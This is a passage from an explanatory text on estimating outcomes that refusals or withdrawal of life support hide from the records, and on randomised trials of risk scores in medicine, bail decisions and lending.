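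Waiting poses a risk to the patient as well as occupying an intensive care bed. Graham describes a "window of opportunity" soon after the injury, when the patient depends on life support and will die quickly without it. Later the patient may be able to breathe unaided and may survive for years in a condition they would have found unacceptable. Fear of this outcome pushes families and doctors to decide early. Graham proposes treating aggressively at first and accepting the withdrawal of life support later, including artificial feeding, once it is clear that the patient will not recover to a level they would have wanted.

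## Handling outcomes that withdrawal or refusal has hidden

The matched comparisons above use similar patients who got help to estimate how those who did not would have fared with it. Anyone who trains or tests a risk score lacks the same information for every refused person in the data. Developers can enter an outcome for that person, leave the person out, or treat the outcome as unknown. The first two choices assume something about what the help would have achieved.

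Suppose the treatment in the running example is life support, so every patient who doesn't get it dies. The hospital treats all 1,000 patients with a good outlook but only 500 of the 1,000 with a poor outlook. If it treated everyone, 600 of the 2,000 patients (30%) would do badly. The table shows what an auditor would estimate if doctors chose the 500 at random, and if they instead refused the sicker half of the poor-outlook patients based on information that isn't in the records. In the second case, 50% of the refused patients would have done badly even with treatment, compared with 30% of the treated poor-outlook patients.

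| Method | Assumption | Estimated risk under help, random refusals | Estimated risk under help, sicker half refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every refused case as a bad outcome | Nobody refused would have done well with help | 45% | 42.5% |
| Drop the refused cases | Refused people would have done as well with help as those who got it | 27% | 23% |
| Reweight the people who got help | The records hold every fact that affected both decision and outcome, and some people of every kind got help | 30% | 25% |
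| Impute outcomes from similar people | The same, and the measure of similarity picks out the facts that matter | 30% | 25% |
| Ask experts | Experts can judge what would have happened | Depends on the experts | Depends on the experts |
| Report a range | None, if the range covers every possibility | 20–45% | 17.5–42.5% |

Reweighting lets treated people stand in for refused people of the same kind. A poor-outlook patient here had a 50% chance of treatment, so each treated one counts twice (1 ÷ 0.5). Imputation gives each refused person the outcome of a similar treated person, which produces the same answer in this simple case. Both methods are right if refusals were random, but too optimistic if doctors had good reasons for refusing treatment that nobody recorded. The auditor cannot tell from the records which is true. If 30% of the treated poor-outlook patients did badly, the risk for the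 refused ones could have been 30%, 50% or anything else.

Lenders call filling in the outcomes of rejected applicants "reject inference". *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight accepted applicants or extrapolate from them. Only extrapolation produces estimates for a kind of applicant the lender has never accepted, and the lender has no repayments to check those estimates against.

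### How dropping cases can turn a score upside down

Dropping refused cases seems cautious because it leaves only observed outcomes, but the resulting model may not predict what the decision-maker needs to know. *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings* describes a coma model trained only on patients who lived. Its developers reasoned that some withdrawals might have been mistaken and that a model trained on the resulting deaths could repeat the mistakes. But their model predicts how well patients recover if they survive, and a doctor at the bedside does not know which patients will.

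Dropping cases can also reverse a score's ranking. In an invented example, 1,000 emergency patients have a normal ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and 50 of them have heart disease that the ECG cannot detect. Doctors test the 40 with the most worrying symptoms and find disease in 30. Another 1,000 have an abnormal ECG, and 300 of them have heart disease. Doctors test 600 and find disease in 280. Disease is more common with a normal ECG than with an abnormal one among tested patients (75% against 47%), but less common among untested patients (2% against 5%). A model that uses only the ECG and learns only from tested patients would rank the untested patients in the wrong order.

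Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this pattern in real data. They trained three models on the ECGs of emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. They then applied the models to patients from about 66,000 emergency visits without catheterisation or a stress test. The AUCs for major cardiac events within 30 days of these visits were 0.38 to 0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

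The different outcome in the second group could explain some of the drop, since people have cardiac events for reasons other than a missed diagnosis, but it can't easily explain all of it. A model trained to detect blocked arteries, which often leave visible traces on an ECG, reached an AUC of 0.71 for the same events in the same untested patients. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.31.

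Schubert and colleagues also tried reweighting in a simulation. It prevented the reversal when the weights were based on the true chance of being tested, but not when they were based only on the information available to the model. Calculating the true chance required clinical signs that the model lacked. An auditor can more easily copy their other check, which is to look for an outcome that is also recorded for people who were refused, even if it is an imperfect substitute for the one the score predicts.

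### Three methods tested on simulated patients

In *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment in the Analysis*, Healy, Edlow and Bodien (2025) compared dropping patients whose life support was withdrawn, counting their outcomes as bad, and reweighting the remaining patients. They used simulated patients with brain injuries, whose outcomes without withdrawal were known. The 10,000 simulated datasets had 500 patients each and were based on figures from TRACK-TBI, the US trauma study. Six recorded characteristics, such as age and injury severity, and one unrecorded characteristic affected recovery. If everyone had stayed on life support, 27.5% would have had a good outcome after six months, meaning at least partial independence at home.

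| What determined withdrawal | Drop the cases | Count as poor outcomes | Reweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Only patients who would do badly anyway could lose life support | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Age | 30.0% | 22.4% | 27.5% |
| The six recorded characteristics | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| The unrecorded characteristic | 30.0% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| All seven characteristics | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

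Counting withdrawals as poor outcomes worked only when doctors never made a mistake, and dropping them worked only when withdrawal was random. Healy and colleagues consider random withdrawal unlikely because patients whose life support is withdrawn are older and more badly injured. They think the last row is closest to real practice, and in that row reweighting came within 0.7 percentage points of the true value.

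That error is small for the whole group, but it comes from the patients whose outcomes are hidden. They made up about a quarter of each dataset, so the error among them was about 3 points. It would be larger if more patients had life support withdrawn or if the unrecorded reasons mattered more. In the simulation, the unrecorded characteristic affected recovery no more than any single recorded one did, but a real doctor may rely heavily on an impression that is never recorded.

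The row for the unrecorded characteristic is also puzzling. Withdrawal in that row was unrelated to the six recorded facts, so reweighting on them should have given about the same answer as dropping the cases. Reweighting appears to do better there, but an auditor should not take this as a sign that it corrects for unrecorded reasons for withdrawal.

### Stopping the clock at withdrawal

Another method, censoring, keeps the part of each patient's history that doctors observed. Suppose 100 patients are in a coma on day three. Doctors withdraw life support from 40 that day, and 15 of the other 60 later wake. Counting the 40 as failures to wake gives a 15% chance of waking. Censoring instead treats the 40 as not yet awake up to day three and as unknown afterwards, so the estimate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. In a model that includes patients' characteristics, censoring assumes that the patients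 who lost life support would have woken as often as similar patients who stayed on it.

Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, compared the two approaches using 1,254 comatose patients from hospitals in Pittsburgh and Birmingham, Alabama, of whom 29% woke. The model that censored patients at withdrawal had an average AUC of 0.93 in Pittsburgh and 0.83 in Birmingham. The model that counted withdrawal as failure to wake consistently predicted a lower chance of waking for patients who were likely to have life support withdrawn.

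We would expect this from inherited self-fulfilment, but the comparison doesn't show which predictions were right for those patients. If doctors withdrew life support because of bad signs that the data left out, the censored model was too optimistic. The researchers conclude only that censoring may reduce the bias.

### Asking experts what would have happened

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to judge the missing outcomes one patient at a time. The study covered 2,391 patients who arrived in a coma at a Pittsburgh medical centre between 2010 and 2022. It excluded patients whose life support was withdrawn solely because of wishes they had recorded in advance.

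Of the 2,391 patients, 620 had a good outcome, meaning they regained consciousness and left hospital alive, even if they depended on others. Another 340 had a poor outcome, meaning they met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The remaining 1,431 had an uncertain outcome. According to the paper's detailed figures, 867 of these died after doctors withdrew life support for a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, although the abstract describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal. The researchers classed the 564 as uncertain because doctors might have held back treatments such as dialysis.

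Thirty-eight experts from several countries reviewed the uncertain cases by video, in groups of three or four. They saw a summary of each case with the original brain scans and EEGs, and could ask for more details. Each expert then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". They made 4,381 estimates in total.

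| Chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts disagreed | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 patients (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The paper's headline finding is that 913 patients (63.8%) had a chance of recovery. This figure adds the second and third columns for the 1% threshold, so it counts a patient if at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. It does not mean that 63.8% would have recovered, and the median estimate was below 1%. The disagreement between experts matters more for an audit, because for nearly half of these patients, whether the chance of recovery reached 1% depended on which expert a developer asked.

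The experts knew that the patients in the uncertain group had died, and how, and this could have made them more pessimistic. They had also gained their expertise in a field where doctors rarely find out whether a withdrawal was a mistake. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others. They may have shared the hospital's habits, or the others may have been less sure because they didn't know the hospital.

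To check the experts' accuracy, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered and concealed their outcomes. The median estimate for these patients was the highest on the scale, above 50%, and the most pessimistic was between 25% and 50%. However, the experts saw information up to the day these patients left hospital, so they may have seen signs of improvement. A patient whose record ends with withdrawal on day three is harder to judge. Because all 30 had recovered, the test also could not show whether the experts were too hopeful about patients who would not recover. When experts rated 34 cases again at least a year later, the median difference was zero steps, so their answers were fairly consistent.

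### Reporting a range

A range can show how much the records leave unknown. Its lower end counts only the bad outcomes seen among people who got help, as a share of everyone. Its upper end adds every person whose outcome is hidden:

highest possible risk under help = lowest possible risk under help + share of people whose outcome under help is hidden

The same arithmetic works for good outcomes. In the Pittsburgh data, at least 620 of the 2,391 patients could recover, because they did. If all 1,431 uncertain patients could have recovered too, the total would be 2,051. Without further assumptions, the share who could have recovered is therefore somewhere between 25.9% and 85.8%. Assumptions about the uncertain patients lower the upper end:

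| Assumption about the 1,431 uncertain patients | Highest share who could have recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| The 518 whom every expert rated below 1% could not have recovered | 64.1% |
| The 564 who died of organ failure or another arrest could not have recovered | 62.2% |
| No patient's chance was above the threshold that every expert put it below | 36.6% on average |

The 64.1% figure is still calculated as if each of the other 913 patients were certain to recover, including many to whom no expert gave more than a 5% chance. The last row makes fuller use of the experts' estimates. It caps the chance of recovery at 1% for the 518 patients, 5% for the next 470 and 10% for the next 240, and sets no cap for the 203 whom at least one expert rated at 10% or more. That adds at most about 256 expected recoveries to the 620. The resulting range is far narrower, but it depends on the experts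 not having been too pessimistic.

Elmer and colleagues consider the full range too wide to be useful for prognosis. It can still be useful in an audit, because it shows that this hospital's records could not establish how many patients would have recovered with treatment. If a lender rejected only 5% of applicants and 3% of all applicants defaulted, the range would be 3% to 8%, which might be precise enough.

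The auditor should calculate the range of possible outcome rates separately for each score, since hidden outcomes tend to cluster among people with poor scores. If a hospital refuses 10% of its patients, the range for all patients is 10 percentage points wide. But if that 10% includes everyone with the worst score, the range for that score runs from 0% to 100%.

Developers can also use ranges to retrain a model. Valdrighi and colleagues, who showed how badly retraining on accepted applicants alone can go, propose setting a lower and upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying. The model then trains on observed repayments for accepted applicants and on the worst case within the limits for rejected ones. For a standard kind of scoring model, they prove that the distance between this model and one retrained with every outcome is at most

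(R/γ) × average of [limit width for rejected applicants, 0 for accepted ones]

where R is the largest size an applicant's data can have and γ measures how sharply the training error rises away from its minimum. The gap shrinks if the lender rejects fewer people or can set tighter limits. Earlier decisions can help tighten them. If the lender used to accept a kind of applicant it now rejects, the old repayments are informative, provided that people's chance of repaying changes only gradually as the model changes.

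In a simulated lending market, this method came close to matching the results of retraining with every outcome. Its guarantee holds only if the true chances fall within the limits. If the lender has never accepted a certain kind of applicant, the only limits that need no further assumptions may be 0% and 100%.

### Models that agree on known cases and conflict on hidden ones

A developer might try several methods of handling hidden outcomes and keep whichever predicts best. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) tested this approach in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, using data from 2,676 cardiac-arrest patients. Outcomes were known for 1,026 patients and hidden for the other 1,650, whose life support had been withdrawn. They trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the hidden outcomes. Six used ratings from the panel of 38 experts, which were available for 1,428 of these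 1,650 patients.

| How the model handled withdrawn patients | Withdrawn patients with a predicted chance of recovery of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Dropped them | 30.1% |
| Dropped them and reweighted the rest | 31.0% |
| Counted them all as unable to recover | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient kept on life support | 23.4% |
| Used every expert rating separately | 6.7% |
| Used the average expert rating | 6.9% |
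| Used the most optimistic rating | 0.6% |
| Used ratings only where experts agreed, in either direction, on the 1% threshold | 10.9% |
| Used ratings only where experts agreed the chance was 1% or less | 43.9% |
| Did the same and reweighted | 42.7% |

On patients with known outcomes, all ten models had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93, so the usual accuracy test gave no reason to prefer any of them. But if doctors had withdrawn life support whenever the predicted chance was 1% or less, they would have done so for half of these patients using one model and for almost none using another.

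For 323 of the 1,650 withdrawn patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the model based on the most optimistic rating predicted over 70%, while the one that copied the most similar patient predicted under 5%. For another patient, the same two models disagreed in the opposite direction. Recalibration would not resolve such conflicts, because the models also ranked patients differently. Seventy-four patients were in the top third of one model's predictions and the bottom third of another's.

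The researchers call this problem label indeterminacy, meaning some outcomes are unknowable and developers have no principled way to choose between methods of filling them in. Several of the assumptions were false in these data. Reweighting requires overlap, but some kinds of patient had almost no chance of staying on life support. Families' views also affected decisions but were missing from the records. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that counting every withdrawal as correct contradicts the purpose of building a model to improve doctors' decisions.

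Part of the spread comes from a coding choice. The researchers turned each expert rating into the top of its band, so "1% to 5%" became 5% and "over 50%" became 100%. This raised the predictions of the models that used those ratings, and using midpoints would probably have brought some of the ten models closer together. The coding doesn't explain all of the conflict, because the four models that used no expert ratings also disagreed. For 202 patients, the model that counted withdrawals as correct gave a chance of 1% or less, while the one that copied the outcomes of similar patients gave over 10%.

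An auditor can repeat the test on any score with hidden outcomes. The auditor separates the cases with known outcomes from those with hidden ones, measures accuracy on the known cases, and counts how many hidden cases cross the cut-off when the developer switches methods. Schoeffer and colleagues also want developers to report which method they used, why they used it, and which of its assumptions they checked.

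One suggestion is that some tools should stop predicting the hidden outcome and instead predict something observable, such as how experts have judged similar cases. Doctors would then at least know when a case is contentious, though the experts could still be wrong. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related idea in simulations that included hidden outcomes like those in child-maltreatment screening, where an agency learns what happened only if a worker investigates a call. Combining observed outcomes with consistent human decisions worked best except in the situation where the method was known to fail. Consistency is useful only if the shared judgement is correct, and under inherited self-fulfilment staff may consistently refuse people who would have benefited.

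### Can anyone learn from hidden mistakes?

Mertens and colleagues argue that doctors and researchers cannot learn from the outcomes of patients taken off life support because of a poor prognosis. As with Hans, the record looks the same whether the prognosis was right or wrong. Even the deaths of patients who would have done badly anyway cannot be used to judge the test, because nobody can tell which patients those were.

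When a hopeful prognosis is wrong, doctors see the patient survive in a condition that the family may find unbearable, which gives them a strong reason to be less hopeful next time. But when they withdraw treatment after a poor prognosis, they never find out which patients would have recovered. Mertens and colleagues warn that this imbalance could make doctors steadily more pessimistic. Continuing treatment to check a poor prognosis would correct the imbalance, but it might leave the patient in the state that everyone wanted to avoid. Mertens and colleagues therefore see a conflict between caring for the current patient and learning for future ones.

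The argument is sound for an individual patient, since no method in this section can establish whether Hans would have woken. It is weaker for groups, because other patients who had the same result and stayed on life support can reveal a prognostic test's error rate. In *Estimating the False Positive Rate of Absent Somatosensory Evoked Potentials*, Amorim, Ghassemi and colleagues (2018) calculated the 7.7% false-positive rate for the nerve-stimulation test by adjusting for an assumed withdrawal rate of 80%. The estimate's accuracy depends on that adjustment, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 13%.

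Mertens and colleagues accept such estimates as a partial remedy and ask researchers to use them when judging new tests. They also recommend using data from countries where withdrawal is rare, and hiding new test results from the treating doctors. If a doctor asks to see a hidden result and uses it, they advise removing that patient from the study. This keeps the result from influencing the outcomes the study counts, but it can bias the study in another way because the removed patients are unlikely to be a random sample. Healy and colleagues' simulations show how far dropping a non-random set of cases can shift an estimate.

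Expert panels are less independent than they appear because the experts learned from the same one-sided feedback. Long-term follow-up, as at the Charité, provides real outcomes for patients whom doctors kept on life support despite poor findings, but not for the kinds of patient from whom doctors always withdraw it.

Few researchers use even the partial remedies. University of Florida's *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors* (2025) summarises a review of 221 studies of prognostic tests after cardiac arrest. Only 43 reported taking any step to reduce self-fulfilling bias, and 25 said they had hidden results from the treating team. The rate at which doctors withdrew life support was given in 27 studies, and for most of the others a reader cannot work out how wide the range of possible outcomes should be.

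How far the argument applies to other kinds of help depends on whether what happens to people after a refusal can still show that the refusal was a mistake. An applicant whom one bank rejects may borrow from another and repay, and a credit bureau may record the repayment. A prisoner refused parole will usually be released eventually, but will be older and have spent longer in prison, so their later behaviour is a poor guide to what they would have done if released earlier. If a hospital withdraws life support from every patient with a certain test result, its records contain no outcomes to reweight or copy from patients with that result who stayed on it. The hospital must then rely on outside evidence or experts' opinions until some patients with that result stay on treatment.

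## Randomising the score or the help

An organisation can obtain the outcomes missing from its records by making some of its decisions at random. Random assignment doesn't depend on anything about a person, including facts that nobody wrote down, so two large groups formed this way differ, apart from luck, only in what happens to them next. An auditor can randomise three things. The results below are for the running example and assume that staff always follow the score.

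| What chance decides | Question | Bad outcomes in the running example | What the experiment can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which staff, sites or cases get the score | Does using the score change decisions and outcomes? | 45% of all patients with the score, 30% without it | Harm from refusals that began before the score |
| What the prediction says | Does the outcome depend on the prediction? | 70% of poor-outlook patients marked for refusal, 40% of those marked for treatment | The same, and effects that cancel out |
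| Who gets help among people the score would refuse | How would refused people do with help? | 40% with help, 70% without it | Whether the score caused the refusals |

An auditor who suspects inherited self-fulfilment needs to randomise the help. If doctors refuse to help the poor-outlook group out of habit, regardless of the score, the first two experiments will show no difference.

### Showing the score to some staff and not to others

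Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best way to show that a score is safe to use. Researchers randomly choose which doctors can see the score, then compare the average outcomes of all patients in the two groups. Both groups work during the same months, so a new policy or a general trend affects them equally, unlike in a comparison of the years before and after launch.

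Randomising doctors instead of patients also limits spillover. A doctor who sees scores for half of the patients may learn which facts produce a poor score and start treating the other half accordingly. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on a bail trial to examine how the estimated effect changes with the share of a judge's cases that come with a score.

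Spillover can also occur between the people who are scored. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, randomised whether workers could see an algorithm's score for a child. The researchers assigned each child once, at the first referral during the trial, and successfully scored 6,852 children. They left 603 children out of the analysis because a sibling was already in the trial and the sibling's assignment could have affected them.

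A cluster trial needs more people, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so a trial that needed 42 patients in each group would need 82. That is only about four doctors in each group, and one unusually strict doctor could distort the result. Recruiting more doctors with fewer patients each would be better.

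Two trials with American judges randomised individual cases or defendants instead. Both tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judge receives the scores and a recommendation based on them. The help here is release without cash bail. As *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out, the bail decision doesn't fully determine whether someone leaves jail.

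*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate the case numbers, because a clerk assigned them in sequence. Scoring every case and hiding half the scores is good practice in any trial of this kind, because it lets researchers compare people with the same score across the two groups.

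*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The trial randomised each defendant once, and that assignment applied to all of the person's arrests. Judges made these decisions from paper files, without a hearing.

| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
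| Same, if the PSA recommended release | | | 20% | 28% |
| Same, if the PSA recommended against it | | | 15% | 16% |
| Arrested or cited for a new offence | 28% | 27% | 16% | 17% |

The percentages come from combining the counts and shares in the two papers. The follow-up for new offences lasted one year in Dane County and two in Utah.

In Dane County the score made almost no difference, although with about 945 cases in each group, chance could hide an effect of up to 4 percentage points on the judge's decisions. In Utah it clearly changed decisions, mostly by leading judges to release more of the people the PSA recommended for release. Judges treated the others much as they did without it, which a single average for all defendants would not have shown. An auditor looking for harm from refusals would therefore find little sign of the first link, that a poor score leads to less help.

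The contrast between the two places shows the risk of relying on a result from elsewhere. The Dane County judge already released three-quarters of defendants without cash bail, while the Utah judges released fewer than one in five, so a lenient recommendation had much more room to change decisions in Utah.

Detention can keep the rate of new offences down for a time even if it makes later offending more likely, so the similar rates don't show that bail decisions are harmless.

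### Randomising the prediction itself

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), a test for whether predictions affect outcomes. An organisation can run it while still collecting data, before training a model.

1. Choose a set of cases and a significance threshold, usually 5%.
2. For each case, toss a fair coin to decide whether the prediction is "good outcome" or "bad outcome", ignoring everything known about the person.
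3. Pass the prediction to whoever would normally use it, and wait for the outcome.
4. Count the good and bad outcomes in each of the two groups.
5. Compare the counts with a chi-squared test, or with Fisher's exact test if one of the counts is zero. If the p-value is at or below the threshold, the predictions affect the outcome.

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The coin toss is essential because a real prediction depends on the person's characteristics. People predicted to do badly usually do worse than others even if nobody reads the predictions, so comparing their outcomes with other people's would often raise a false alarm.

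The sample-size formula follows from the chi-squared test. Let α₀ and α₁ be the rates of bad outcomes under the two predictions, with N people in each group. If the prediction made no difference, both groups would be expected to have N(α₀ + α₁)/2 bad outcomes. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. With average results it equals

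χ² = 2N(α₀ − α₁)² / [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²]

At the 5% threshold, the statistic has to reach 3.841. Setting χ² to that value and solving for N gives

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The required number grows quickly as the two rates approach each other. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of cases available. When both rates are near 50%, the smallest detectable gap under the formula is about 14 percentage points with 100 people in each group, and still 1.4 points with 10,000.

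They tested OPAB on simulated outcomes, some built from real datasets on subjects such as diabetes and loan approval. It detected large effects with few cases and seldom raised false alarms. They also compared it with their own reconstruction of the method Adam and colleagues suggested, which checks for a change in sensitivity after launch. OPAB detected effects more consistently with a tenth of the cases. When only wrong predictions can change outcomes, an accurate model makes too few mistakes for the older method to detect an effect. OPAB avoids this problem because a coin toss gives the wrong prediction about half the time.

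To try the test on real data, they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated the position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and even with samples of 100,000 the test detected it only 52% of the time. These results show how the test performs when the effect is weak and the outcome is rare, but they are little evidence about risk scores, since a position on a web page is not a forecast about a person.

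OPAB assumes that a prediction affects everyone in roughly the same way. Suppose refusal raises the risk by 20 percentage points for half of the people and lowers it by 20 points for the other half. People who were refused and people who weren't would then have equal rates of bad outcomes, and the test would find no effect even though the prediction changed many people's outcomes. A positive result still means that predictions affect outcomes, but they may also do so when the result is negative.

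In the Dane County trial, the score's effects on women and men may have partly cancelled out. With the score, 84% of women were released without cash bail, compared with 79% without it. For men, the share was 72% with the score and 74% without it. Imai and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and differences of this size could be due to chance. An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing the important groups in advance and testing each one separately, but each group then needs a full sample of its own.

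Slow outcomes are another difficulty, because a test of two-year insolvency takes at least two years and stopping early leaves out unresolved cases. Recording errors can also produce a false result in either direction. If staff discover that the predictions are random, they will probably ignore them, and the test will then measure nothing useful.

### How many people a trial needs

For poor-outlook patients in the running example, the two rates are 40% and 70%. The formula gives 3.841 × 0.99 / 0.18 = 21.1, or 22 people in each group. But the formula puts the average result almost exactly at the threshold, so by chance about half of all trials of that size would fall below it and miss the effect.

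Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that a real effect of the expected size would be detected four times in five. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 40% against 70%, this gives 42 people in each group. The number rises steeply if staff follow the score only some of the time. If they treat everyone with a good prediction but refuse only half of those with a poor one, the rate in the second group falls from 70% to 55%. This halves the gap from 30 points to 15 and roughly quadruples the sample, to 173 people in each group.

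| Comparison | Rates of bad outcomes | OPAB formula | 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor-outlook patients, staff always follow the prediction | 40% and 70% | 22 | 42 |
| Poor-outlook patients, staff refuse half of those marked for refusal | 40% and 55% | 86 | 173 |
| All patients, score hidden or shown, staff always follow it | 30% and 45% | 81 | 163 |
| All patients, score hidden or shown, staff refuse half of those marked for refusal | 30% and 37.5% | 306 | 623 |

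The last two rows include the good-outlook patients, who get treatment either way and so dilute the effect. If the hospital calculates scores for everyone, as the Dane County court did, it can restrict the main comparison to patients above the cut-off. It would then need 84 poor-outlook patients in total, from an intake of about 168, instead of 326 patients of both kinds.

An auditor should decide the smallest harm worth detecting before the trial begins. Otherwise they could easily run a trial too small to detect that harm, with 22 people in each group for example, find no harm, and report that the score is safe.

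### Giving help to people the score would refuse

The clearest example of randomised help comes from lending. For *Expanding Credit Access* (2008), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that charged poor workers about 200% annual interest on four-month loans. Its managers suspected that branch staff were rejecting too many applicants.

Over two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches assessed about 3,000 first-time applicants, using a credit score and their own judgement. They approved 1,405, rejected 705 as clearly uncreditworthy, and classed 787 as borderline rejections. For the borderline group, a computer randomly displayed "approve" for 325 applicants and "reject" for 462. The chance of "approve" was 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for the rest, and the analysis adjusted for this.

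Officers had a financial incentive to avoid risky loans and did not always follow the computer. Only 53% of the applicants marked "approve" received a loan, compared with 2% of the others. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared all applicants by what the computer had displayed, whether or not they got a loan. If they had compared borrowers with non-borrowers, the officers' choices would have biased the result again.

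An independent firm that did not know about the experiment surveyed 80% of the applicants or their households six to twelve months later. The researchers also obtained credit bureau records after one and two years.

| Outcome | Effect of an "approve" message | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In work at the time of the survey | +11 points | Statistically significant |
| Someone in the household had gone hungry in the past month | −5.8 points | p = 0.03 |
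| Household income above the poverty line | +7.4 points | p = 0.07 |
| Applicant's level of stress | About 8% higher | p = 0.11 |
| Had a numerical credit score after one year | +7.6 points | Statistically significant |
| Had a numerical credit score after two years | +6.7 points | Statistically significant |

These figures understate the effect of a loan, because nearly half of the applicants marked "approve" did not get one. If the message affected people only by getting them a loan, then

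effect of a loan = effect of the message / difference in the share who got a loan

For employment, this is 11 / 0.51, or about 22 percentage points. It applies to applicants who got a loan because of the message, not to all 787.

All of the applicants had confirmed jobs when they applied, and Karlan and Zinman think the loans helped people keep their jobs, for example by paying for transport. If the lender's score had predicted job loss, refusing these applicants would have helped to make the prediction come true. But the score predicted repayment, and refusing applicants only hid whether they would have repaid.

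The credit bureau results suggest a further loop, in which one refusal could make the next more likely even if the applicant's ability to repay had not changed. Applicants whom the lender refused were more likely to have too little credit history for the bureau to score them. Having a numerical score was associated with a 19% higher chance of approval at this lender, after adjusting for several other factors.

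The trial also provides direct evidence of risk under help. Of the 172 borderline applicants who received loans after an "approve" message, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those approved normally. The lender concluded that the extra loans were profitable. But its officers had picked the 172 from the 325, probably choosing the safest. The repayment rate for all 325 could be anywhere from 38%, if none of the other 153 would have repaid, to 85%, if all of them would have. The 705 clear rejections had no chance of a loan, so the trial provides no evidence about them. An auditor who wants to know about people with the worst scores has to include some of them in the trial.

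Even a perfectly run trial of help measures only the average effect. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types by how they would behave with and without cash bail. Some would stay out of trouble either way, and some would reoffend either way. Cash bail would stop a third type from reoffending and cause a fourth type to reoffend. A trial can measure the difference between the shares of defendants in the third and fourth types, but not the size of either share. In the running example, a 30-point benefit could mean that treatment saves 30 patients in 100 and harms none, or saves 35 and harms five.

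### Testing whether a worse price causes default

Lenders often respond to a poor score by charging a higher interest rate instead of refusing the loan. People who accept a high rate may be riskier to begin with, so their more frequent defaults do not show that the interest rate caused them. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two explanations in a second experiment in South Africa. They sent 57,533 former clients loan offers with randomly chosen interest rates, and 4,348 took out a loan.

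After a client had accepted the advertised rate and the lender had approved the loan, a computer sometimes revealed a lower rate. Clients who had accepted the same offer therefore paid different rates by chance. Any difference in repayment between them had to come from the rate, not from who had chosen to borrow.

The rate had a weak effect. On one measure, cutting it by one percentage point a month reduced the share of months in arrears by about 3%, but this was only marginally significant. The other measures showed no clear effect. This gives limited support to the concern, raised earlier by Kehrenberg and colleagues, that charging risky borrowers more makes them default.

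A promise about future loans had a larger effect. Some clients, also chosen at random, were told they would keep their rate on new loans for a year if they repaid on time. Default was 13–21% lower among these clients. Repayment can therefore depend on how people expect a lender to treat them later, as well as on the terms of their current loan. A score that keeps someone on poor terms whatever they do might remove a reason to repay, although the experiment did not test that directly. The clients all had good repayment records, so people with poor scores might react differently to the price or the promise.

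### Keeping a group outside the score

A score may stay in use for years after a trial ends, while the help, the population and the model all change. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose keeping a holdout set, a part of the population whose care the score does not guide. Developers fit each new version of the model to data from this group, so the old version's effects do not contaminate the data.

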